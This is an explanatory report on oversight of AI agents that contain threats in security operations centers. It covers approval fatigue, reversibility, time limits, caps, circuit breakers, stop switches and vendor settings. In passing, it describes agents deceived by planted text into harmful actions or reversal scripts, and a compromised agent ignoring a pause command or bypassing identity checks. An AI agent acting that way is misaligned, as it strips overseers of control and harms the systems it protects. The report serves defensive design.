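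When the AI wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group. Relying on the AI was still fairly reasonable. Bono had told the analysts that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and they correctly cleared 86% of the harmless emails, compared with 65% for the control group.

The result was different when the AI wrongly called an email malicious. Of the analysts who saw such a verdict, 54% accepted it, but 48% of the control group also called the same emails malicious, and the difference could easily be chance. Bono concludes that analysts don't accept the AI's "malicious" verdicts without question. This is only partly reassuring for an approval system, since about half the analysts would have called a harmless email malicious with or without the AI. However, the analysts were judging emails, and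 they might take more care before shutting down a server that processes a company's orders.

Microsoft, which sells the agent, uses the trial's results to argue that the agent should close emails it considers harmless without human review. The trial does show that review adds less protection when analysts see the AI's verdict first, but a SOC could keep the review and hide the verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found, in a fact-checking task, that showing people only the AI's evidence helped when the AI was right and didn't hurt when it was wrong.

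An approval request always reveals some of the system's verdict, because a proposal to isolate a server implies that the server is compromised. But designers can leave out the confidence score, or have approvers judge the evidence before they see the proposed action.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. The most detailed figures come from coding agents, not security operations centers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post put the figure at 93%.

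These rates alone don't prove carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average stops only about one harmful request. To tell the two apart, an organisation needs to know which requests were harmful.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one prompt in each person's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is much stronger evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, although the testers had no real systems at risk and Anthropic was arguing for replacing human approval with an automated check.

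Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or the plans may need more changes. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners about such prompts. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

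Field evidence from a SOC suggests that people may also agree often because the output is easy to check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months in a university SOC, where the researchers built an AI system that investigates alerts and drafts reports. Analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases. The researchers attribute this mainly to presenting the evidence in the format analysts use when working by hand, which made it easy to verify. However, reuse doesn't prove that analysts verified each report. The system could also only read data, so nobody was approving a containment action.

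### Two hundred requests a day

Even an attentive approver has limited time. At three minutes each, 200 requests a day take ten hours, longer than one person's shift. The following figures are invented, but they show which changes save the most time. Each row includes the changes above it.

| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every request | 200 | 3 | 10 h |
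| Software acts alone on 140 cheap, reversible actions | 60 | 3 | 3 h |
| The other 60 requests arrive as 20 plans, one per incident | 20 | 5 | 1 h 40 min |
| Software gathers the evidence beforehand | 20 | 4 | 1 h 20 min |

Risk tiers save the most time, but they allow some mistakes. In *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (Gibson, 2026), Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the IT company Dariel, suggests that organisations may have to accept errors in one or two percent of automatic actions. With 140 automatic actions a day, that is about one to three mistakes. If each took 15 minutes to find and reverse, the repairs would take less than an hour a day, compared with the seven hours saved.

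Batching means approving several related actions together. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems in which users approve a whole plan instead of each step. One bad action can pass among several good ones, such as isolating a finance server listed with infected laptops. The approver should be able to remove one target, and the gateway should tie the approval to the exact list that remains. The system should batch requests by incident rather than at fixed times, because holding them until the next hour would delay containment.

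Better evidence may not save time. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, participants took about five seconds less with a statement of the combined effect than with a full log, but twice as long as with a short description. The time freed by tiers and batches is better spent on careful review. Ten minutes per plan would be enough to phone a server's owner when the evidence is doubtful, and the 20 plans would take 3 hours 20 minutes in total.

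Daily totals also don't show how many requests arrive in the worst hour. If an attack produced 40 separate requests at once, a lone reviewer who spent three minutes on each wouldn't start the last one for almost two hours. The reviewer would finish only nine in the 29 minutes the average intruder takes to spread.

### Which approvals to keep

One argument against requiring human approval for every response is the volume of alerts. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that companies face more than 3,000 alerts a day and that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep up. If every alert led to one three-minute approval, staff would spend 150 hours a day approving 3,000 alerts.

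Reviewers also refuse some correct actions, so adding more of them wouldn't solve the whole problem. In a model from *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026), a person who recognises 90% of real attacks reviews every alert. Compared with minimal review, this cuts the share of false alarms that lead to action from 12.6% to 0.7%, but lowers the detection of real attacks from 97.1% to 88.5%. Missing more attacks to avoid mistaken actions might be worthwhile for an order database but not for laptops.

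Too many prompts also encourage people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how common such damage is.

Anthropic goes further and replaces most human approvals with a second model. That model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having them review the commands it let through would have added little. But an earlier version of the model missed 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded the agent's instructions, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

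The usual reply to the scaling argument is to require approval only for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to undo. Slankamenac would let software isolate one laptop but require approval for actions that have wider effects or are harder to reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sets an order for these decisions: refuse forbidden actions, then allow low-risk ones, and send the rest to a person.

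Human approval works only if rules settle most cases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. People who reviewed every action approved 40.3% of the seven excessive actions. Another group first wrote standing rules, which reduced approval prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they still had to review.

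That group had chosen "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, leaving most decisions for later. The comparison is imperfect because their rules determined which prompts they saw and Yan recruited some of them separately. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that fewer requests will make people more careful.

Cost and reversibility have to be separate tests for whether an action needs human approval. Software can reconnect an isolated order database in seconds, but the company won't recover every order it lost while the database was offline. If a SOC automated all reversible actions, it would therefore make some of its most expensive mistakes without human review.

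## Limiting, undoing and stopping an action

A company must define reversibility precisely before it can sort actions by it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six government agencies in five countries, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and prioritising reversibility over efficiency. It also recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks, which would exclude much of the containment that companies want to automate. A company that uses agents for riskier tasks needs limits that reduce the damage when the software makes a wrong decision.

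### What counts as reversible

A strict test of reversibility is whether the system can undo every change an action made, in the same product and with the authority it already has. Restoring from a backup or other saved copy doesn't count.

| Action | What the system can put back | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a device | The network connection | Reversible |
| Kill a process | The program can start again, but the contents of its memory are gone | Irreversible |
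| Quarantine a file | The file, but only from a saved copy | Irreversible |
| Grant a permission | The previous permissions | Reversible, although anything the holder did in the meantime remains |

Under the strict test, quarantining a file counts as deleting it, even though an administrator can usually restore the file with a click. The saved copy is a safeguard that someone has to maintain. Security products delete quarantined files permanently after a set number of days, and a file can also be lost for good if someone has configured the quarantine store badly.

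Killing a process discards the contents of its memory. Little is lost if the process is a stuck web server, but the memory of a suspicious program may be an investigator's only evidence.

The test gives some odd results because it doesn't account for the harm an interruption causes. For example, isolating the order database passes, but quarantining one document fails.

A second condition is that staff must be able to undo the action faster than the damage spreads. Suppose they take 20 minutes to notice that the software has wrongly isolated the order database, and one minute to release it. At the $50,000 an hour assumed earlier, the mistake costs $17,500. Cutting the release to one second would save only about $800, but noticing the mistake after five minutes would save $12,500. Automatically alerting the database's owner as soon as the software isolates it is therefore worth much more than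 a faster release.

### The limits in order of use

A company can limit an action before it starts, while it is in force and after it has gone wrong.

| Limit | What triggers it | Who should control it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A proposed action | Engineers who keep the model of the network current |
| Narrow scope | The choice between permitted actions | The SOC, with the owners of the affected systems |
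| Time limit | A clock that starts with the action | The SOC sets the length, and an analyst can extend it or end it early |
| Rollback | A mistake that someone has noticed | The analyst on duty |
| Cap | The number of recent actions | The SOC manager |
| Circuit breaker | Repeated failures | Software opens it, and a person resets it |
| Stop switch | A person's decision | Anyone on shift can use it, but only a manager can lift it |

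The agent shouldn't be able to change any of these settings, because an attacker who deceived it could then remove the limits first.

### Simulation and narrow scope

Some simulations test only the rules. Triage Warden's *Policies Guide*, the documentation for an incident-response tool, describes a dry-run setting in which the software logs what it would do without doing it. A separate simulator checks a single request. If an engineer tests a request to isolate a machine called "dc-primary", the simulator rejects it and identifies the rule responsible, which protects any machine whose name begins with "dc-". This helps engineers find badly written rules, but it doesn't predict how the isolation would affect other systems.

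Predicting side effects requires a copy of the network. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a response system that first tries each containment measure on such a copy and looks for failures that would spread, such as those caused by isolating the only DNS server.

The prediction's accuracy depends on how closely the copy matches the real network. If engineers built the copy from last week's traffic, it would omit any connection that wasn't used that week, such as one the payroll system uses once a month. The real network can also change between the simulation and the action, so a simulation result should expire after a few minutes.

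Narrow scope means choosing the smallest action that would stop the attack. If a laptop is sending data to one hostile server, blocking that connection disrupts its user much less than isolating the laptop.

An intruder with several ways to reach a device can get around a block on one of them. In *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook*, Kelly (2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation that used products from Darktrace, Kelly's employer. The intruders communicated through Cloudflare Tunnel, a service that relays traffic through Cloudflare's servers, and also used SSH and Chrome Remote Desktop, two tools for controlling computers remotely. Blocking any one of these would have left the others available. Software that starts with a narrow block should therefore keep monitoring the device and be ready to isolate it.

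### Actions that expire

A time limit ends a mistaken action even if nobody notices the mistake. But a correct action can also expire before anyone has removed the attacker.

In the healthcare case, Darktrace's software blocked suspicious connections for a limited time so that staff could respond, but the attack continued after the blocks expired. Although the software kept blocking connections as the attack progressed, the intruders copied out more than 80 gigabytes of data in late December 2025 and encrypted the organisation's data in January 2026. They had probably been in the network since October, so the expired blocks were only one of several failures.

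Keeping every block in place until a person ends it would avoid this problem, but a mistaken block could then stay in place indefinitely if forgotten. Checking the device before release, as suggested earlier for the order database, works better. The check can't just look for new alerts, because malware on an isolated laptop may be quiet only because it is cut off from its operator, and may become active again when the timer runs out.

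The software could instead use the isolated laptop's link to the security service to confirm that the malicious program is gone. It could then restore access to a few business applications while keeping other connections blocked for another hour. If the check fails, the software should extend the isolation and page someone. For a system that is expensive to take offline, such as the order database, it should page someone well before the isolation expires, since either extending the isolation or lifting it could be harmful.

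The timer can also fail. If the agent has to send the release command and crashes first, a healthy machine could stay isolated indefinitely. Where possible, the firewall or EDR product that enforces the block should run the timer, so the release doesn't depend on the agent.

### A prepared rollback

A rollback plan, written before an action is taken, sets out how to undo it. The request form in Agent-Lock has a field for one, and SENTINEL-RL requires the agent to write a reversal script for every action it proposes. The script goes into the incident ticket, where an analyst can run it with one click.

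An undo script saves time, but one that simply reverses the command can do harm. Suppose an agent disables a list of accounts, including a former employee's account that was already disabled. A script that enables every account on the list would reopen the former employee's account. The system should record each account's state just before the action and restore that state when the action is undone.

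A correct record can still go out of date. Suppose an agent disables an account at 2:00 and an analyst finds separate evidence against its owner at 2:30. Running the undo script at 3:00 would restore the owner's access despite that evidence. The script should therefore check whether anyone has changed the account since the agent acted, and ask the analyst before overriding that change.

A deceived agent may also write a harmful reversal script, and an analyst in a hurry to reconnect a server may run it without reading it. The policy check should therefore examine the script as carefully as it examines the original action.

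### What the SENTINEL-RL tests covered

SENTINEL-RL divides actions into three tiers. Looking up evidence is automatic. Reversible containment, such as quarantining a mailbox, runs automatically after a second model has checked the agent's evidence. Irreversible actions need a person's approval.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested how well their software investigates attacks, but not how well it contains them. They trained a small decision model on login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by an authorised team, and tested it on eight days of records not used in training. The model found 87% of the labelled attack events, with a precision of 91%. If the software had isolated a machine for each attack it reported, about one isolation in eleven would have been wrong.

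In a separate test of 100 runs, the system took a median of 6.3 seconds from the first warning to a written recommendation, and spent 60% of that time writing the explanation. According to the abstract, this figure includes human approval, but the measured stages end when the explanation appears on the analyst's screen.

The decision model can take five actions. Four look up evidence, and the fifth ends the investigation with a verdict, so the tests included no action that needed to be simulated on the network copy or reversed. The paper reports no results for the network copy, the reversal scripts or the stop switch, which is supposed to return the system to basic rule-based logging in under a minute.

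The paper is also inconsistent about how much the system does alone. The tiers allow some containment without human approval, but another passage requires a person to approve every infrastructure change. If that passage is correct, the system cannot contain any threat autonomously.

The classification of actions has a similar problem, because it lists disconnecting a machine as irreversible although software can reconnect it. Requiring approval for this may well be sensible, since disconnecting a server can be expensive. But if "irreversible" also covers actions that are only expensive, an analyst can no longer use the label to tell which mistakes software can undo.

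### The shortcuts Defender deleted

Even a minor deletion can be hard to undo, as a Microsoft Defender error showed in 2023. On 13 January, a faulty update caused one of Defender's rules to delete harmless files, mainly the shortcuts people use to open programs. The rule was meant to stop macros, which are small programs inside Office documents, from calling certain Windows functions.

*Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), Microsoft's own account, states that the error affected only customers who had set the rule to block. Microsoft released a corrected update that fixed the detection but did not restore the deleted shortcuts.

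Microsoft then published a script that recreated Start menu links for a "significant sub-set" of the affected applications. Administrators could add other programs to the script, or users could repair each application through Windows settings.

By 23 January the script had reached version 5.0. It searched for lost files in the earlier copies that Windows sometimes keeps, but it could recover web links only if such a copy existed. Users had to sign out and back in to see the changes, and Microsoft advised anyone still missing taskbar icons to run the recovery tool again. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some users made their own fixes because they found Microsoft's fixes problematic.

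The rule's effects had to be repaired separately from the rule itself, and the same applies to AI agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends being able to roll an agent back to an earlier version that behaved well, but doing so would not release the machines that the faulty version had isolated.

A similar error in 2026 was apparently easier to repair. *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* (Underhill, 2026) reports that a Defender update of 30 April flagged legitimate root certificates as malware. Windows uses these certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust, and some administrators reported that Defender had removed them. *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), a post from the company that issues the certificates, says a further Defender update should restore them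 automatically. One likely reason the repair was easier is that a root certificate is identical on every computer, while each user has a different set of shortcuts.

### Caps on actions per period

Triage Warden's sample settings include values for the cap described earlier. They allow 10 isolations an hour and 50 a day. The limits for disabling users are 5 an hour and 20 a day. Each incident is also limited to 10 actions of any kind.

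Suppose a faulty detection flags 3,000 healthy laptops at once, and the SOC notices after 90 minutes. With these limits, the software would have isolated only 20 of them by then. If nobody noticed all day, it would stop at 50.

The same cap would slow the response to a real outbreak. If ransomware reached 40 laptops at once, the software would isolate ten immediately and ten more after each hour, so the last ten would stay connected for three hours. An attacker could also make the software reach the cap by setting off alarms on ten unimportant machines before attacking the important ones.

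For this reason, when the cap is reached, the system should page someone who can raise it. Triage Warden recommends an alert when its limits trigger frequently, because the cause may be a bad setting or an attack in progress. A company could also set separate caps for laptops and servers, so that false alarms on laptops don't use up the cap for servers.

The count should cover the previous 60 minutes, as in the monitor described earlier. If it reset on the hour, the software could isolate ten machines at 09:59 and ten more at 10:00.

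### Circuit breakers

A cap limits how much the software does, while a circuit breaker stops it when its actions aren't working. In Podala Narasimha's design, the breaker stops the agent and a person takes over the incident if the agent repeatedly fails to fix the same object, the policy check keeps rejecting its requests, or a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it.

The paper's example is an agent that keeps restarting an application when the fault is in a database the application depends on. Each restart makes the outage worse. A security agent could get into a similar loop if it keeps killing a malicious program that a second, hidden program restarts. After three attempts, a person should look for the hidden program or isolate the machine.

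This breaker is much better at detecting useless actions than mistaken ones. If a harmless program on a laptop triggers an alert about unusual traffic, isolating the laptop stops both the traffic and the alert. The breaker stays closed because the signal improved, even though the isolation was a mistake. A SOC could add another breaker that counts reversals and halts automatic isolation after, for example, analysts release three healthy machines within an hour.

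Attackers can try to open the circuit breaker on purpose, perhaps with malware that restarts often enough to look like a series of failed repairs. With a single company-wide breaker, this would turn off automatic response everywhere. A separate breaker for each machine limits the loss to that machine, but it won't detect a fault that causes one failure on each of a hundred machines. A company probably needs both, with a higher threshold for the company-wide breaker.

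### What a stop switch leaves behind

A stop switch lets people halt automatic response when they decide it is doing more harm than good. In Triage Warden, the switch pauses pending actions and blocks new automated ones. Staff can still act manually, and the tool still receives alerts and looks up evidence. Only an administrator or manager can turn the switch off.

Pressing the switch doesn't return the company to where it was before the software started acting.

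| What remains | Example | What staff need to do |
|---|---|---|
| Actions already in force | Twelve laptops are still isolated | Check each one, then release it |
| Queued jobs | The EDR server still holds an isolate command for a laptop that is switched off | Cancel the command in the EDR product |
| Releases that were due | The agent can no longer end its own temporary blocks | End them by hand, or let the firewall's timer do it |
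| Credentials | The agent still has a key to the firewall | Revoke the key |

Any attack under way also continues when the software stops. The six agencies recommend that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, but ransomware may spread while the agent waits for an answer. A company could have a separate switch for each action, so that staff can halt a faulty isolation rule and still let the software quarantine files.

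A compromised agent may ignore a command to pause, so stopping it is harder than pausing a faulty one. Podala Narasimha's procedure revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its running copies, cuts off its network access and ends its sessions at the gateway. Podala Narasimha argues that revoking the identity is enough even if the agent keeps running, because the agent must pass an identity check to reach any system it manages. Revocation won't stop an agent that can bypass this check, for example with a firewall password that someone gave it during testing.

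Revocation may also take time. Some systems accept an access token until it expires without checking whether anyone has cancelled it, so an eight-hour token could keep working for most of a working day after someone uses the switch. The agencies recommend issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when an agent needs them. They also note that some agents create sub-agents, and they want any authority passed between agents to be recorded and to expire. Without that record, staff might revoke the main agent's key and miss those of its sub-agents.

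The switch that stops the agent has to work even when the network is down. If the agent has isolated the sign-in server, an administrator may be unable to sign in to the page with the stop button. At least two people should be able to use the switch without relying on any system the agent can disconnect.

Before restarting the agent, staff should review the paused actions, since they may have repaired some of the machines in the meantime. If planted text misled the agent, staff must also check its stored notes, or it could read the same false note and try to isolate the same healthy server again. Podala Narasimha recommends memory that staff can restore to an earlier point.

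## What customers can set

Most companies buy automatic response instead of building it, so they can use an exemption, an approval step or a time limit only if the product has a setting for it. These settings vary widely. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how to limit attack disruption, a Microsoft Defender feature that contains devices and accounts during an attack. Darktrace's software learns how each device normally behaves and can block departures from that pattern. Palo Alto Networks writes and maintains the "autonomous playbooks" that respond to alerts in XSIAM, its platform for SOCs, according to its *Manage autonomous playbooks*. Kaseya's *Configuring SOC settings* covers a hired SOC that IT providers use to protect their clients.

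In this comparison, "unspecified" marks a point that the vendor's pages on these settings leave open.

| | Microsoft Defender | Darktrace | Palo Alto Networks | Kaseya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default state | On | Unspecified, but many customers start with human confirmation | On for installations created since 31 May 2026, with empty exemption lists | Each company inherits its IT provider's settings |
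| Who may change it | A Security Administrator | The customer's security team | An administrator, though every user can edit the exemption lists at first | The IT provider's administrators |
| Finest unit of control | One account, one address or one group of devices | A device, a time or a type of event | One playbook, account, address or domain | One type of action in one company |
| Approval option | None for attack disruption | Yes | Yes, for actions the vendor has marked | Yes, through separate response rules |
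| Automatic expiry | Yes, for isolated devices | Yes, in the healthcare case described earlier | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Record kept | A history of actions, with an undo button | Unspecified | A log for each case, and an audit log of overrides | Unspecified |

### Exempting a machine or an account

A Defender administrator can exempt individual accounts, single network addresses and address ranges, but can exempt devices only by group. To exempt the order database, the administrator would have to put it in a group of its own and turn off automated response for that group. This would also turn off Defender's other automatic investigation and repair on the server, so the company can't turn off isolation alone.

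Microsoft advises against exemptions because they weaken protection against serious attacks. Agent-Lock's rule for core assets has the same drawback. But the customer, rather than Microsoft, bears the losses from an outage, and a hospital could sensibly exempt its booking system if an analyst is always available to act on alerts about it.

Palo Alto Networks' *Automation Exclusion Center* describes exemptions that apply to playbooks, typed commands and AI agents. This is a good design because an agent can't avoid an exemption by running the same command another way. However, each exemption policy covers a fixed set of commands that customers can't extend, so an agent could still do the same damage with a tool outside the set.

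The exemption policies are on by default, but their lists start empty, so they protect nothing until someone fills them in. Any platform user can edit the lists unless an administrator restricts access, which Palo Alto Networks recommends. Without that restriction, an intruder who stole a junior analyst's login could add that account to the list and prevent a playbook from disabling it.

A broad exemption can do similar harm by accident. Palo Alto Networks' *Manage automation exclusion policies* gives the example of exempting every email address that ends in a company's own domain. This makes sense for a playbook that blocks outside senders, but in a policy about disabling users it would exempt every employee, including any whose password an attacker has stolen.

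### Approval settings that don't cover isolation

Defender has five automation levels for each group of devices:

| Level | What happens after an alert |
|---|---|
| Full | Defender investigates and repairs automatically |
| Semi, core folders | It repairs automatically, except in core system folders, where it asks first |
| Semi, non-temp folders | It repairs temporary and download folders automatically and asks about everything else |
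| Semi, all folders | It investigates automatically but asks before any repair |
| No automated response | It neither investigates nor responds automatically |

Even at the fourth level, Defender does not ask before isolating a machine. Microsoft states in its setup guide that attack disruption still acts without approval at the "Semi" levels, which control repairs such as removing a malicious file. For automatic containment, administrators can only include a device group or exclude it.

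In *Unveiling Autonomous Playbooks* (2026), Palo Alto Networks promises that its playbooks will not take any "sensitive or impactful" action until an analyst approves it. The vendor decides which actions qualify. Customers can see a flag on each one, but they can't edit a playbook to require approval for others. A customer that disagrees with the vendor about an action can turn off the whole playbook or, if a policy covers that action, exempt the assets concerned.

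Darktrace gives customers more choice. In human confirmation mode, the software shows the action it would take and a person confirms it, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Darktrace reports that many customers start in this mode and switch to full autonomy within weeks. Customers can also restrict automatic action to certain times, devices or events. A company could require confirmation during office hours and let the software act alone at night, when an approver takes longer to answer.

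The software can also choose between milder and harsher actions. From roughly the least to the most disruptive, they are:

- blocking one kind of connection, such as file sharing with a particular server
- allowing only traffic that is normal for the device, or for similar devices
- blocking all incoming or outgoing traffic
- quarantining the device completely

The second option would let a clerk keep using the ordering system while stopping the laptop from contacting an unfamiliar server. It could still interrupt rare but legitimate work, such as a year-end transfer to the auditors. It would also do little against an intruder who uses the clerk's normal applications. Darktrace advertises "surgical precision" for these responses but gives no error rate with the claim.

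### Authority given to a hired team in advance

A managed service needs its permissions set before an attack starts. Kaseya lets an administrator separately allow its SOC to isolate devices, stop or remove processes, uninstall software, disable Microsoft 365 accounts and end their sessions. Each IT provider sets defaults for all its customers and can override them for an individual customer.

A company may be unable to change the settings itself. Only the IT provider's administrators can, so a dentist whose computers Kaseya monitors would have to ask the provider. The checkboxes also don't distinguish between laptops and servers. A provider can write "never isolate the booking server" in a box for special instructions, but this works only if the analyst on duty reads it.

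Customers also enter planned maintenance in a text box. Kaseya says this gives analysts context and reduces unnecessary investigation. It doesn't prevent isolation, so the Saturday-night upgrade could still trigger it unless an analyst noticed the entry.

A customer who doesn't authorize the SOC to isolate machines may still have them isolated automatically. Kaseya's SOC settings define what SOC staff may do, separate rules determine when responses run, and each detection product has its own configuration. According to Kaseya's documentation, one of these products, Datto Ransomware Detection, can isolate a machine automatically under its own settings. An administrator who wants no automatic isolation has to check all three.

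Sophos' *MDR threat response* describes a simpler choice between three modes. In "Authorize", Sophos contains threats and then tells the customer. In "Collaborate", it needs written consent first, though there is an option for it to act when nobody answers the phone. In "Notify Only", it takes no action. Sophos' *MDR setup* says customers can also block Sophos staff from remotely accessing a group of sensitive devices. However, the three modes don't let a customer authorise isolation while refusing other kinds of containment.

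Expel, another managed service, has customers turn on each automatic repair separately. Its analysts decide when to use one, and software carries it out. For at least one EDR product, customers can also list the machines the software may act on or must leave alone (Expel's *Cybereason*). A company could use such a list to authorise isolation for office laptops only, which neither Kaseya's checkboxes nor Sophos's modes allow. If the software can't complete a repair, Expel assigns the job to the customer, who therefore still needs someone available.

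### Undoing an action and opting out

An administrator can reverse a containment in Defender by finding it in the action history and selecting "Undo". In the edition for small businesses, attack disruption is on without any setup, and Microsoft requires the Security Administrator role to release a device or account. A company with only one such administrator should appoint a second, because a mistaken isolation could otherwise last as long as that person is away.

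Other software can also reverse a containment by accident. Microsoft warns about programs that regularly check that every current employee has an active account. If Defender disabled a stolen account during an attack, such a program could turn it back on and let the attacker in again.

Customers can't turn attack disruption off completely in Defender's settings. They have to open a support case titled "Attack disruption opt-out" and briefly explain their decision. Alerts continue afterwards, but the automatic actions stop. Microsoft says the explanations help it improve the feature. The extra step also discourages customers from opting out after a single bad incident. But a support case is a poor way to stop the feature in an emergency, because a faulty detection could isolate many machines before Microsoft responds. Changing the automation level of the affected device groups is probably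 faster, and staff should practise it.

XSIAM administrators can turn off autonomous playbooks themselves, but according to Palo Alto Networks' *Enable autonomous playbooks*, turning them back on reactivates any rules that staff had disabled by hand. For example, if a SOC had disabled a rule because it kept locking out the sales team, turning the feature off and on again could restart the lockouts. The SOC should keep its own list of the rules it has disabled.

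### Thresholds and updates the vendor controls

Neither Microsoft nor Palo Alto Networks documents a setting for how strong the evidence must be before these features act. Microsoft applies its 99% threshold to every customer, so a company can't lower it, even if it would accept many more mistakes on ordinary laptops in exchange for isolating them earlier. The company could write its own playbook for laptops with a lower threshold, but would then have to maintain it.

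Customers also have little control over changes in how the software makes decisions. Microsoft describes continuous engineering "rather than a single static release point", so customers have no fixed version to examine, hold back or return to. Palo Alto Networks applies playbook updates "without any dependency on the user", and new playbooks start out active, so a SOC that has reviewed every playbook may be running different ones a month later.

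The review would be shallow anyway, because customers see only a playbook's high-level structure and its important commands. Palo Alto Networks presents this as an advantage, since most SOCs lack the time and expertise to maintain good automation themselves. That may well be true for a small team. However, a vendor can distribute bad playbooks, as well as corrections, to every customer at once.

A company can keep its own count of mistaken actions, although it may take years to learn much from it. If Defender isolated 20 devices in a year and made no mistakes, its true error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The company would need about 300 isolations without a mistake to show that the error rate was at most 1%. Vendors have enough cases to calculate separate error rates for laptops, servers and administrators' machines, so customers should ask for them.

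### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

In 2024, customers of CrowdStrike, one of the largest sellers of EDR software, learned how much the timing of updates can matter. The company's sensor, the program it runs on each computer, received two kinds of update. CrowdStrike occasionally released new versions of the sensor itself and let customers stay one or two versions behind. It released "Rapid Response Content", which defined the suspicious behaviour the sensor looked for, much more often and sent it to everyone.

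At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released a faulty content update for Windows. It triggered a logic error that crashed computers, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024). The company corrected the update 78 minutes later, at 05:27, but this did not repair the machines that had already crashed. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates* puts the number of crashed machines at more than 8.5 million.

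The version setting controlled only one of the two kinds of update, though it appeared to control both. A customer that kept every sensor two versions behind could still have lost the use of its computers that morning.

CrowdStrike (2024) promised afterwards to send content to a small group of systems first, to widen the release in stages, and to let customers choose when and where updates arrive. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* reports that it has since added the release stages. CrowdStrike's *default_content_update_policy* shows the controls that customers have now. For each of four categories of content, they can:

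- join an early-access group or wait for general release
- delay a general release by up to 72 hours
- stay on a chosen version
- pause updates altogether, except for content that CrowdStrike considers critical to the system

A short delay isn't always enough. If these settings had existed in July 2024, a one-hour delay would have delivered the faulty file at 05:09, 18 minutes before the correction. A two-hour delay would have avoided that file.

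Waiting also carries a security risk, because the sensor might not recognise a new attack until it receives the update that describes it. A company could send each update to its laptops immediately and to its most important servers four hours later. The delay helps only if other machines install the update first and somebody notices when they fail. If every customer waited four hours, CrowdStrike's own test systems and the early-access group would have to catch every fault.

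The outage was a crash rather than a wrongful containment, but a faulty detection update could make software isolate healthy machines just as quickly. The documented settings for attack disruption and autonomous playbooks include no such delay. Microsoft releases new detectors gradually, which should limit the damage, but it decides which customers get them first.

### From shared intelligence to an automatic block

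Customers have more control over evidence they bring in themselves. An indicator is a technical trace of an attacker, such as an address or file fingerprint, that organisations share so that others can detect or block it. Suppose a trade association warns its members about an internet address that a ransomware group has used. A member could block it automatically after these checks:

| Check | What the company decides | Result for this address |
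|---|---|---|
| Source | Whose reports may lead to a block | The association is on the approved list |
| Confidence | How reliable the report is | 80 out of 100 |
| Age | How quickly the report loses value | It arrived today, so it keeps its full score |
| Local sightings | Whether the company's machines already use the address | None has contacted it in the past month |
| Known harmless addresses | Whether the address belongs to a common service | No match |
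| Observe only | How long to log matches before blocking | Two days, with no legitimate traffic |
| Expiry | When the block ends | When the score falls below 50 |

If a local sighting showed the sales team using the address every day, the company would have to find out why before blocking it. The address might belong to a supplier that shares a server with the attackers, or the sales team's computers might be infected.

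MISP is a free platform that many organisations use to share such reports. An indicator can pass through several organisations before one acts on it, and that organisation may not know who first reported it. Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues warn in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (2019) that adversaries could share false information to harm the recipients. For example, an attacker might report the address of a company's payment provider. A company should therefore let only sources it has chosen trigger automatic blocks, and use everyone else's reports for alerts.

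### How an indicator loses its score

MISP gives each indicator a base score from 0 to 100. The score depends on how much the recipient trusts the source and on labels the source attached, such as "completely confident" (100) or "fairly confident" (50). The recipient chooses how much weight each kind of label gets.

In MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019), an indicator has one label worth 100 for the reliability of its source and another worth 75 for how believable a phishing message is to its victims. If the labels have equal weights, the indicator's base score is 87.5. For blocking decisions, the second label should probably have no weight, because an address that sends a clumsy phishing message can be as hostile as one that sends a convincing message.

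The score then falls with time according to this formula:

$$\text{score}=\text{base}\times\left(1-\left(\frac{t}{\tau}\right)^{1/\delta}\right).$$

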